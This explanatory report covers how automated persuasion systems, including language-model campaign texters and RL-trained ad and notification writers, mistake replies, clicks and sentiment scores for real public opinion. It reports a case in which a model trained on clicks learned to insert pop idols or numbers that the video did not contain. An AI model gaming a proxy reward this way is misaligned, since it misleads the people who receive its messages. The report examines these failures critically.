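# How automated persuasion systems misread public reaction

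## How an automated messaging system learns from its audience

An automated persuasion system is software that writes or chooses messages meant to change what people think or do, sends them to a large audience, and uses the reactions to decide what to send next. Political campaigns, advertisers, app companies and public health agencies use such systems. In older systems, people wrote the messages and the software only chose among them. In newer ones, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) also writes the messages and sometimes answers people who reply.

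Senders rarely see the result they care about. A campaign wants votes, but the ballot is secret. A health agency wants people to take an HIV test, but they may do so weeks later at a clinic that has no link to the agency's social media account. Replies, clicks and likes arrive within minutes and are easy to count, so the software uses those counts as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the sender cares about. A proxy may be a good or poor guide to that outcome, and the sender can't tell which from the count alone.

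### The loop, step by step

Suppose a campaign wants undecided voters to back its candidate. Its staff measure progress toward that goal with something they can count, such as replies to a text message. A language model drafts ten opening texts. Software randomly assigns each voter one of the ten, sends the texts, and logs every reply, click and request to stop. It uses these reactions to score each text, for example by replies per thousand sent. It then sends more of the texts that scored well, drops the others, has the model draft new ones similar to the high scorers, and repeats the process.

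The most important decision comes at the start, when staff choose to measure success by counting replies. Every later step relies on that choice without testing it. If an irritating text draws more replies than a convincing one, the system selects the irritating text, and the next ten drafts resemble it.

The simplest way to run the comparison is an A/B test. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) describes the basic form, in which the sender shows each of two versions to a random share of users and adopts the one that gets more clicks. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the message, so a large gap in clicks must come from the messages. This test does not show whether either version worked better than sending nothing. To find that out, the sender needs a holdout group,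 a random set of people who receive no message.

A/B tests are wasteful because half the audience gets the worse message until the test ends. A bandit algorithm (named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine) starts sending more people the message that is doing better while the test is still running. Suppose 2% of people click on message A and 3% on message B, and the sender has 20,000 people to reach. An even split brings about 500 clicks. A simple bandit might split the first 2,000 people evenly and, if B is ahead, send B to nine in ten of the rest and a randomly chosen message to the others. In that case it brings about 580 clicks. But the software then collects little new evidence about the message it rarely sends, and an early lead can be luck. Slow harms, such as people leaving the list after a month, may appear only after most of the audience has received the winning message.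 *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the language-learning app Duolingo among the companies that use bandits for notifications.

Reinforcement learning changes the writer of the messages as well as the traffic. A training process has the language model produce texts, gives each text a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-reward texts become more likely. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Meta. They took past Facebook ads for which advertisers had tried several wordings with the same image and the same target audience, and in each pair marked the wording with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. From these pairs they trained a reward model, a second program that scores new texts. The language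 model then wrote ads, and training pushed it towards a high value of

reward-model score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set the weight of the two penalties. The length penalty was a repair: the model had tended to write ads that were too long.

In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 US advertisers, those given AdLlama, a model trained on click data, got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate a curated set of ads. According to a footnote, clicks stand in for purchases, which are so rare that the data are too noisy to train on. That is a sensible engineering reason, and it probably explains many other proxies. Models can also be trained for other targets, and some of the 19 language models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested had extra training aimed explicitly at persuasion.

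### Attitudes, expressions and behaviour

A score can fail to distinguish between private attitude, expressed attitude and behaviour. Private attitude is what a person thinks or feels about the subject of a message, whether or not they show it. Expressed attitude is what the person says or signals where the sender or others can observe it. Behaviour is what the person does, such as buying, voting or signing. This includes compliance, which is doing what a message asks, with or without agreeing with it.

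It is easy to mistake use of a tool for satisfaction with it. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that the advertisers were more satisfied with the model's output. They may have been, but adding a variation takes one click and commits the advertiser to little. An advertiser with no strong opinion of the new texts might add a few to see how they performed.

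The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A landlord texts "Reply YES if you support the renovation" to the 1,000 tenants of an estate. Two hundred reply YES and the other 800 do not answer. The landlord sends the same text to a second estate of the same size and gets the same result.

| | First estate | Second estate |
|---|---|---|
| YES replies | 200 | 200 |
| Repliers who privately favour the plan | 190 | 80 |
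| Silent tenants who privately favour the plan | 480 | 160 |
| Tenants who later sign the consent form | 90 | 180 |

The message earns the same score on both estates, although 670 tenants favour the plan on the first and only 240 on the second. Most of the supporters on the first estate did not bother to say so, while more than half of the YES replies on the second came from people who thought it unwise to be missing from the landlord's list. Waiting to see who signs does not correct the error, because the second estate produces twice as many signatures. Worry about who keeps the list leads tenants there to sign as well as reply.

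### Campaign texts before the 2026 midterms

In the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used language models to text with voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how one vendor, Convos, does this. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and events. The system then sends short "starter texts", and an AI agent answers anyone who replies until they ask it to stop. Campaigns differ in who writes the first text. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategist Eric Wilson says a person almost always writes and sends it, and the AI takes over once the recipient replies.

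Campaigns use automated messaging systems to win support for a candidate, or sometimes to raise donations and turnout, and the systems learn from their conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the agents can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. In a company announcement, *aKillion and Subtext Launch IONCandidate for Political Campaigns* (2026), Subtext says its product adds every exchange to the voter's file, automatically tags it by sentiment, and uses the results to sort voters into groups for later targeting. What one voter writes in June can therefore affect the messages thousands receive in October.

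Most voters who receive automated campaign texts don't reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the group's figures: more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, about 1%. Taylor won easily, but neither the victory nor the 10,000 conversations show whether the texts contributed. A holdout group of undecided voters who got no texts would have helped, because the group could have compared turnout using public records and surveyed both sets of voters about how they voted.

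Other vendors report higher response rates. A partner at Vector Political told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those continue for ten texts or more, so between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people contacted has a long exchange. He described this as "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". He may be right in absolute numbers, since 20,000 to 30,000 conversations is far more than a volunteer phone bank would manage. But these people chose to talk to a campaign's bot, and there is no reason to expect the rest of the list to think as they do.

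In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Convos co-founder Andrew Missey argues that campaigns inherited measures such as impressions and open rates from broadcasting and never questioned them. He considers engagement and the quality of conversation stronger indicators of whether a message worked. His criticism of the old measures is persuasive, since a count of delivered texts doesn't measure their effect. His case for the new ones is weaker, because he describes the people who reply as "your most engaged audience". A campaign that tunes its texts to please these people learns what works on them, but not necessarily what works on everyone else. This is selection bias, the error that arises because the people observed differ from those not observed.

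aKillion, Subtext's partner, goes further. Its chief executive says in the announcement that candidates can "collect real polling data automatically", and the main example is a campaign in which 2% of nearly 71,000 texts drew a response. A low response rate does not by itself sink a poll, because pollsters start from a sample meant to represent the public and then correct for who answered. Replies to a machine speaking in a candidate's voice have had neither treatment. (The example has other problems. Two per cent of 71,000 is about 1,400 people, and the announcement turns "nearly 14%" of them into donors, which would be close to 200, but counts only 115 contributions.) Subtext also cites an unsubscribe rate of 0.23% on the accompanying emails as confirmation that its approach makes for "a more receptive audience". That reading takes the absence of a complaint for approval. A Cleveland resident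 told Javaid that political texts, sometimes five in a day, leave her "super, super annoyed". If someone in her position deletes a text unread, the log shows the same blank as for a voter who read it, agreed, and had nothing to ask.

### App notifications

Phone notifications come closer to the full automatic loop. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses to bring people back to its app. The company first selected past notifications with a click rate above 0.6%, more than half of viewers watching for a long time, and a "hate rate" (the share of hostile feedback) below 1%. A language model learned from these to write notifications in set styles such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. The company then sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users, and trained a reward model on which one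 got more clicks. For each new video, the language model writes several candidates and the reward model picks one. When checked against pairs with known results, the reward model chose the notification with more clicks about 74% of the time.

The company took dislike into account when it chose its examples, but the final pick depends only on clicks. In a live test, the click-through rate on the rewritten notifications rose by 14.08%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.067%. The second increase was bound to be smaller because the two percentages have different bases and many users open the app without any prompt, but it still amounts to 67,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Neither figure measures whether people were glad they had tapped.

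Bie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the click signal but chose not to deploy it. Clicks jump when a notification mentions a pop idol or a specific number, and the team found that training on clicks can teach the model to insert such details whether or not the video contains them. Companies rarely publish accounts of how optimizing for a proxy went wrong. The engineers caught this problem because they could check the invented details against the video, but that check would not catch a notification that was accurate and annoying.

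Most of what clicks miss is the slow, negative side of the audience's response. Agrawal recommends that companies treat opt-outs, mutes, complaints and uninstalls as hard limits instead of trading them off against clicks. He also points out that people who allow notifications are already more engaged than the marginal users a company most wants to influence. The survey adds that a message can get a high click-through rate through manipulation, such as a false claim that only one item is left in stock.

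### Public health messages

The most carefully tested of these systems, an HIV-prevention project, learns the least from its audience. In *Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States*, Chan, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for good messages for men who have sex with men among the posts people were already writing on Twitter. They trained a classifier to recognise "actionable" posts, which tell readers what they can do or describe what others do. Only 607 of the 13,314 posts in the training set were actionable. The software ranked new posts by actionability, broke ties by number of likes, and passed the top 200 to a researcher, who checked them against official health advice.

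In an online experiment, 260 men rated the selected posts as more actionable, more relevant to them and more likely to change their behaviour than random posts about HIV. The team then sent daily recommendations to 19 health agencies and community organisations covering 42 counties. The recommendations contained roughly equal numbers of selected and control posts, and staff were not told which were which. The agencies published 273 selected posts and 39 controls.

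The result for agency staff was clear, but the public's reaction was much weaker. The selected posts collected 241 likes, shares, replies and quotes in total against 53 for the controls, but only because there were more of them. The selected posts averaged 0.88 per published post and the controls 1.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chan and colleagues did not measure whether more men took a test or used a condom, which was the purpose of the campaign, and they name behaviour change as a subject for later work. They also note that they built the classifier on posts from 2010 to 2018 with no step for taking in new information. The system processes new posts, but the audience's response to them does not change how it selects later ones.

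### Where the readings go wrong

Each of these signals can mislead in a different way. Software that scores the tone of posts can mistake the mood of people who post for that of the whole population. Senders can mistake silence for consent and a completed request for agreement. Where criticism is dangerous, people may publicly state preferences they do not hold, which economists and political scientists call preference falsification. Rulers and automated systems that rely on those statements can then overestimate public contentment. Social platforms that rank posts by likes and comments can promote posts that anger people. A language model trained on any of these signals can learn to elicit that signal without the attitude it is supposed to indicate.

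No known study follows one deployed AI system through the whole chain, from a misread reaction to a changed message to the resulting harm. Survey researchers have measured who doesn't respond, psychologists have studied people who comply without agreeing, and political scientists have studied governments that cannot trust what their citizens tell them. Platform experiments and machine-learning research examine what happens when a system optimizes for a faulty score. Each field tests one part of the chain, usually with a sender and an audience very different from those in the other fields' experiments.

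## Measuring a population's mood from text and reactions

A mood index is a number, usually updated daily or weekly, that estimates how a population feels based on what people post online. Companies follow these indices for their brands, researchers use them to study well-being, and China has an industry that monitors online opinion. A persuasion system can use an index as feedback, much as a texting system uses replies. If posts about a policy grow friendlier after a round of messages, the software counts the messages as a success.

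### From posts to an index

The software first collects posts, for example all public posts from one country or all posts with a certain hashtag. In *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, Tufekci names selection by hashtag as a persistent source of bias. People who add a campaign's hashtag are rarely a cross-section of those with a view on the campaign. The software then labels each post as positive or negative, or scores it for an emotion such as fear. Finally, it averages the results for each place and day.

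The oldest way to label a post is with a word list. The best-known program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), counts how many words in a text appear on its lists of positive and negative words, so "not happy" adds one to the positive count. A classifier is trained on thousands of posts that people have labelled, and can learn that "not" reverses "happy". A language model can label posts without these examples if an analyst describes the categories in a prompt.

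Likes, hearts and angry faces need no classifier, since users choose the label themselves. But an angry face under a news story may be aimed at the event, the politician or the reporter. Platforms also affect how many of each reaction a post collects when they give some reactions extra weight in ranking.

The choice of sentiment tool affects the measured mood. Baumartz, Bagci and colleagues (2024), in *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves*, applied several tools to the same tweets, Wikipedia articles and news. Their labels differed in such regular ways that a program could usually tell which tool had produced them. A company that changes tools mid-campaign may therefore see a jump in measured mood that comes entirely from the software.

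### What language models change

A word list misreads irony because the words themselves are positive. The better language models handle clear cases well. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 invented posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels 97–99% of the time, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that runs on a user's own computer, matched only 4% of the labels on the hard sarcastic posts. A campaign that runs a model of that size on its own computers to keep voters' messages private could miss nearly all the sarcasm in them.

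The top scores probably overstate the models' ability, since Haman kept only posts on which three leading models all agreed. Real irony is often less clear, and Haman cites earlier work in which human readers also labelled sarcasm unreliably.

Coded speech makes mood harder to measure. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected Chinese-language Google Maps reviews that hide complaints from outsiders. The title comes from a review that used the Chinese words for "newspaper eat", which sound like "not tasty" said quickly. When GPT-5-mini guessed star ratings from the text, its average squared error was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.52 on the rest. Such reviews are rare in ordinary conditions, and the team found 19 among 5,391 restaurant reviews. They would matter more on a subject where open criticism is risky.

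*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 could tell if a post contained coded language. On 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, the models were right 79–82% of the time, and 83–84% when the prompt described eleven ways of hiding a meaning. On 800 Chinese reviews, they were right 55–72% of the time without those descriptions and 63–81% with them. Answering "not coded" for every review would have been right 51% of the time.

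Results in other languages vary widely. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites a score of about 84 out of 100 for GPT-4, now an old model, on English sentiment and about 67 on languages with little digital text. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found a gap of only 2 to 7 points between English and South Slavic languages in parliamentary debates. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that models also do worse on English from countries such as India than on English from countries such as Britain, especially with sarcasm. In a multilingual country, an apparent difference in mood between two groups may partly be a difference in how accurately the software interprets each group's language.

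### How a rising share of critics can lower the index

An imperfect classifier can still be useful if its errors stay constant. Let p be the true share of hostile posts, s the fraction of hostile posts that the classifier catches, and f the false alarm rate, which is the fraction of other posts that it wrongly labels hostile. The share it reports is then

r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 20% of posts are hostile, and the classifier catches 80% of those and mislabels 10% of the rest as hostile. The reported hostile share is 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. If the true share then rises to 30% and critics keep writing bluntly, the reported share rises to 31%. But if many of them turn to irony and the catch rate falls to 50%, the reported share falls to 0.5 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 22%.

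| | Before | Critics stay blunt | Critics turn to irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hostile share (p) | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Hostile posts caught (s) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| False alarm rate (f) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reported hostile share (r) | 24% | 31% | 22% |

The number of hostile posts has risen by half, but the index has improved. A persuasion system that had just changed its messages would therefore keep the new ones. With these numbers, the reported share of hostile posts falls whenever the catch rate drops below about 0.57.

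Collecting more posts does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise 22%. The standard correction solves the formula for the true share, p = (r − f) / (s − f), but an analyst who still believes that s is 0.8 gets (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 17%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. Analysts can discover the drop in s only by having people who understand the irony label a new sample of posts.

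A classifier's confidence is only a weak indicator of sarcasm. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) found that a classifier trained on tweets had an average confidence of 0.74 on sarcastic tweets and 0.77 on others. Shroff also found that on 5,000 Yelp reviews, discarding the 14% with confidence below 0.6 raised accuracy on the rest from 82% to 89%. Discarding uncertain posts is sensible if a person then reads them. Otherwise, the index may lose more ironic criticism than sincere praise, even as its measured accuracy rises.

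### Do emotional words show feeling?

So far "hostile" has described posts, which may not reflect how their writers feel. Whether they do was central to a dispute over a famous experiment at Facebook. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. For one group, the software hid some of the friends' posts that contained a positive word from LIWC's list; for another, it hid some that contained a negative word. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. The team then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

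When Facebook hid positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, a change that an index based only on tone would miss. The journal's editor later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about whether users had given informed consent.

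Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network. Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, objected that the design could not show this. Hiding positive posts also makes negative posts a larger share of what remains. In this feed, 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% a negative one, so if no post had both, hiding half of the positive posts would raise the negative share to about 29%. Users may simply have imitated the tone of the posts they saw. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that imitation alone cannot explain why people used more positive words when negative posts were hidden. But the share of positive posts in those feeds had probably risen too, so imitation could still explain the result.

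Direct tests support the doubt about word counts. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) presents four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. Their use of emotion words on Facebook neither predicted those reports nor followed from them. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same people's posts were did predict how they felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed. *The Psychologist* describes a similar result for speech. In a study with 1,579 measurements, the number of emotional words people spoke was unrelated to their mood.

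The experiment therefore shows that a feed can slightly change people's vocabulary, but not whether it changes their mood. If a system fills feeds with cheerful messages and then measures the tone of posts, the score would rise even if people were only imitating the words they saw.

### A test across US counties

Averages over many people might still work where individual measurements fail, because random errors cancel out. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (2020), Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues tested this by using more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 to estimate well-being in 1,208 US counties. They compared the estimates with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two measures rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they move in opposite directions.

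Counties where people used more words from the common lists of positive words tended to have lower life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for LIWC and −0.27 for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 words that people had rated for happiness. A few very frequent words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of LIWC's positive matches, and people used them more in poorer, less satisfied counties. Removing those three words moved LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Lists of negative words did better, and their correlations were in the expected direction.

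When classifiers were trained on whole sentences, positive language predicted higher satisfaction and happiness, as expected. Jaidka and colleagues got the best results by training a model to predict each county's survey answers from all the language in its tweets, without scoring emotion. Its correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict. It could also use words such as "taxes" and "mortgages", which sound gloomy but are more common where people are well off. An index of income and education alone had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction, and most of the text measures weakened considerably once the team controlled for it.

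A model of this kind can rank counties well and still be of little use to a persuasion system, because the number of people who mention their mortgage is unlikely to change in the week that a message annoys them.

### Where indices have tracked surveys

Tracking one population's mood over time is easier than comparing moods across places. If people in one region always write "lol" more often than people elsewhere, the habit distorts comparisons between regions but has little effect on a comparison of Monday and Tuesday within that region.

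For *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021), Pellert, Metzler and colleagues collected 268,128 mood reports from readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* over 20 days in November 2020. They compared the daily share of positive reports with the tone of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum, which they measured by averaging the scores of LIWC and a trained classifier. The correlation was 0.93. In a preregistered test, the correlation for Austrian tweets was 0.63. Readers who never post could also answer the survey, so the forum's mood seems to have matched that of a wider audience. But the study covered only 20 days during the second wave of the pandemic, when much of the country was reacting to the same news.

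In a longer test from Britain, *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion tweets over two years with weekly YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and reserved the last months, from late 2020, to test their predictions. In those months, sadness on Twitter had a correlation of about 0.65 with sadness in the surveys, whether measured by a word list or a trained classifier. For happiness, the classifier's correlation held at 0.55 while the word list's fell to 0.04. For fear, the classifier's correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30. For comparison, Garcia and colleagues found that two parallel weekly polls on voting for Joe Biden in 2020 had a correlation of only 0.66 with each other.

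These are good results for a measure that is cheap and available every day. As *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* notes, surveys are expensive, have low response rates and cannot follow well-being continuously. But the successes concern broad emotions such as sadness. Garcia and colleagues themselves contrast emotion with public opinion, which earlier researchers had found hard to track through sentiment. Emotion may be easier to track partly because people write about the feelings of those around them. Tweets with sad words were 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person. People can notice their neighbours' fear more easily than their neighbours' doubts about a pension reform, but a persuasion system usually needs to measure opinions of the second kind.

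### Bots and changes in who posts

An index can also move when no one's feelings have changed, because it averages over posts and who posts varies. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a policy and 300 are hostile. If bots add 200 friendly posts, the hostile share falls from 30% to 25%. Bots may also move the index indirectly by influencing how people feel. *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, a paper on COVID-19 discussions on Twitter, notes that people can pick up emotions from bots as well as from other people.

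Machine-written posts may be easier to classify by sentiment. Shroff had two small language models rewrite the Yelp reviews while keeping their meaning, and the trained classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 86% on one set of rewritten reviews and 88% on the other. If that holds for political posts, a classifier will read a bot's plain praise more reliably than a person's grumbling. A sender whose own AI agents post in public could end up counting their posts as part of the public's mood.

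Researchers filter out bots with rough rules. Garcia and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They also collected their tweets in July 2021, up to two years after people wrote them, so accounts that Twitter had suspended by then were already gone. A system that adjusts its messages every day cannot wait for Twitter to suspend accounts. Filters also affect the results. When Pellert and colleagues raised their upper limit on followers from 5,000 to 100,000, the Twitter correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

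Changes in which people post are harder to correct for. Men wrote 63.9% of the British tweets for which Garcia and colleagues knew the author's gender, so they calculated the index separately for men and women and weighted the two equally. Jaidka and colleagues reweighted their counties by age, gender, income and education, which changed their correlations by less than 0.10. Reweighting works when the missing people resemble others of the same age or gender who still post.

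Reweighting by age, gender and region fails when people stop posting, or post less, because of their opinion. In a sample of 1,000 posts with no bots, for example, critics might write 400 posts, 240 of them hostile, and everyone else 600, 60 of them hostile, so that 30% of all posts are hostile. If the critics then post half as often, the total falls to 800 posts, 180 of them hostile, and the hostile share drops to 22.5% although nobody has changed their mind. If the critics are spread evenly across ages, genders and regions, the share drops equally in every group, so reweighting the groups cannot correct the error.

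## What silence does and does not show

A mood index can improve when critics post half as often, but most people on a sender's list never post or reply. Non-response is the absence of any observable reaction from someone the sender has messaged. When only about 1% reply, as in the Wisconsin campaign, the sender's picture of the audience depends mostly on assumptions about everyone else.

Suppose a city texts residents a link to its plan for a new parking charge and asks for comments. Six of the people who don't reply are:

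- a woman who changed her number in the spring and never saw the text
- a man without a car who doesn't care either way
- a shopkeeper who likes the plan and sees no need to say so
- a teacher who hates the plan but works for the city and assumes that officials will see her name
- a retired man who answered the last four consultations and is tired of them
- a nurse who blocked the city's number after its third message.

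The city's log has the same blank entry for all six people, although the best next step differs for each. A reminder might help the woman with the new number, if the city can find her, but it would annoy the retired man. The teacher needs an anonymous form.

Extra data can separate some of these cases. A delivery receipt may reveal the dead number, and an app can record who has muted its notifications. But the man without a car, the shopkeeper and the teacher may all have opened the link, read for a minute and closed it. They differ only in their attitude to the plan, which is what the city wanted to find out.

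### A message that silences its critics

Suppose a message about a policy goes to 1,000 people, of whom 400 favour the policy and 600 oppose it. If one in ten people on each side comments, there will be 40 favourable comments and 60 hostile ones, so the share of favourable comments will match the 40% of the audience who favour the policy.

The sender then tries a harsher message that mocks opponents of the policy as selfish. It offends 20 supporters so much that they become opponents. It also makes opponents reluctant to comment, so their comment rate falls from 10% to 2%. Supporters comment as often as before.

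| | First message | Harsher message |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 400 | 380 |
| Opponents | 600 | 620 |
| Favourable comments | 40 | 38 |
| Hostile comments | 60 | 12 |
| Favourable share of comments | 40% | about 75% |
| True support | 40% | 38% |

Software that scores messages by the tone of comments would keep the harsher message and write more messages like it, even though that message lost the sender 20 supporters.

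The distortion follows a simple rule if one works in odds, meaning the number of supporters for each opponent:

odds among comments = odds in the audience × (supporters' comment rate ÷ opponents' comment rate)

For the harsher message, the audience has 380 supporters to 620 opponents, or odds of about 0.61. Supporters are five times as likely to comment, so there are about three favourable comments for each hostile one. The sender sees only this three-to-one ratio, which would also result if 75% of the audience supported the message and both sides commented at the same rate, or if 90% supported it and opponents were three times as likely to comment.

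The raw counts, unlike the percentages, show that the whole improvement comes from the loss of 48 hostile comments, since favourable comments fell from 40 to 38. The message may have scared critics off commenting, in which case true support is 38%, or it may have won over 480 opponents, in which case true support is 88%. If it won them over, the remaining 120 opponents would write 12 comments at the old rate of 10%. The 880 supporters would write 38 if, with few critics left to answer, only 4.3% of them commented.

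### How little the comments establish

A cautious sender could report every level of support that the comments allow. After the harsher message, the sender knows of 38 supporters and 12 opponents (assuming that people comment honestly) and knows nothing about the other 950. If all 950 were opposed, support would be about 4%. If all 950 were in favour, it would be about 99%. These limits are called worst-case bounds. If r is the share of people who respond and f is the favourable share of the responses, then

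r·f ≤ support ≤ r·f + (1 − r)

The distance between the bounds is 1 − r, the share of people who stayed silent. After the first message, the bounds were 4% and 94%. The harsher message raised the favourable share of comments by 35 points but slightly widened the gap between the bounds. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the sender can't tell from the comments alone whether support rose or fell.

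According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran applied such bounds to surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to questions of cause and effect. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that a "lure of incredible certitude" leads researchers to adopt assumptions they cannot defend, because the public and the profession reward exact answers. A company that sells audience analytics has at least as strong an incentive to give exact answers, since few clients would pay for an estimate that puts support between 4% and 99%.

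Opinion polls have the same problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski for a poll with a reported error of about 3%. When they allowed for any possible views among the people who didn't respond, the error grew to about 49%.

Cochran's complaint is fair, because hardly anyone believes that all 950 silent people think alike. The sender can narrow the bounds by learning why some people were silent. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this approach to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's test results were missing because staff had been careless with the data or because the person had moved away. If those reasons are unrelated to whether someone has HIV, worst-case assumptions are needed only for results missing for other reasons.

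The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 recipients. Suppose the sender discovers that a random network fault kept the message from 600 of the 950 silent people. Of the 400 who received it, 38 are in favour, 12 are opposed and 350 are unknown. Support among them could be anywhere from 9.5% to 97%, even though the fault explains most of the silence.

### Why a bigger audience does not help

Most senders avoid such wide ranges by assuming that silent people resemble those who answered. Data are "missing at random" if, among people with the same recorded traits, such as age and region, those who answer and those who don't hold the same views on average. Data are "missing not at random" if, even among such people, the chance of answering depends on the answer itself. Reactions to the first message were missing at random because both sides commented at the same rate. Reactions to the harsher message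 were not, because opponents were only a fifth as likely to comment as supporters. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) describes random non-response as implausible in voluntary surveys, but notes that survey designers usually assume it when they calculate weights.

Suppose the sender delivers the harsher message to a million people with the same mix of views. The sender receives about 50,000 comments, and 75% are still favourable. The usual margin of error shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 0.4, but true support is still 38%. The margin reflects only chance variation in which willing commenters wrote, and a larger audience doesn't correct for the missing views of people unwilling to comment. Manski separates these two kinds of uncertainty and argues that the second, which persists however large the sample grows, is often the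 bigger problem.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng put the point into a formula in 2018:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering and holding the opinion in question, f is now the fraction of the population that answers, and σ measures how much people's opinions vary. The middle term is very large when few people answer. If one person in 3,000 answers, it is about 55. With opinion split roughly in half, σ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.0044, which would be too small to notice in almost any other setting, produces an error of 12 percentage points.

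These values are realistic. Chooi applied the formula to the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. The study picked respondents to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race, yet Trump voters were underrepresented, with an average correlation of −0.0044. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote was 13 points. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of about 19 people would, and the 88 in Wyoming were equivalent to about 17. This is a harsh test, since it includes respondents who didn't vote and leaves out the study's final weights. But those weights use the election result, so nobody could have applied them before the election.

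Chooi also found that correcting the 2024 figures with the average correlation from 2016 cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because Trump voters avoided the survey to a similar extent in both years, and because the 2016 election result showed how far off that year's survey was. Persuasion systems rarely have a comparable result to check their readings against.

Vaccination surveys can also be checked against government counts of doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues found that by May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 dose by 17 percentage points. In India, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a survey with a median of 25,000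 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, agrees that a large sample does not correct bias but objects to judging a survey by a single number, since a survey that gets the level wrong may still be suitable for tracking trends. That is reasonable as long as the same kinds of people stay silent each week, which may be why the Austrian and British mood indices did well. There is less reason to expect this with a persuasion system, because its own messages can change who responds. In the example, the harsher message caused both the fall in support and the silence that hid it.

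### The spiral of silence

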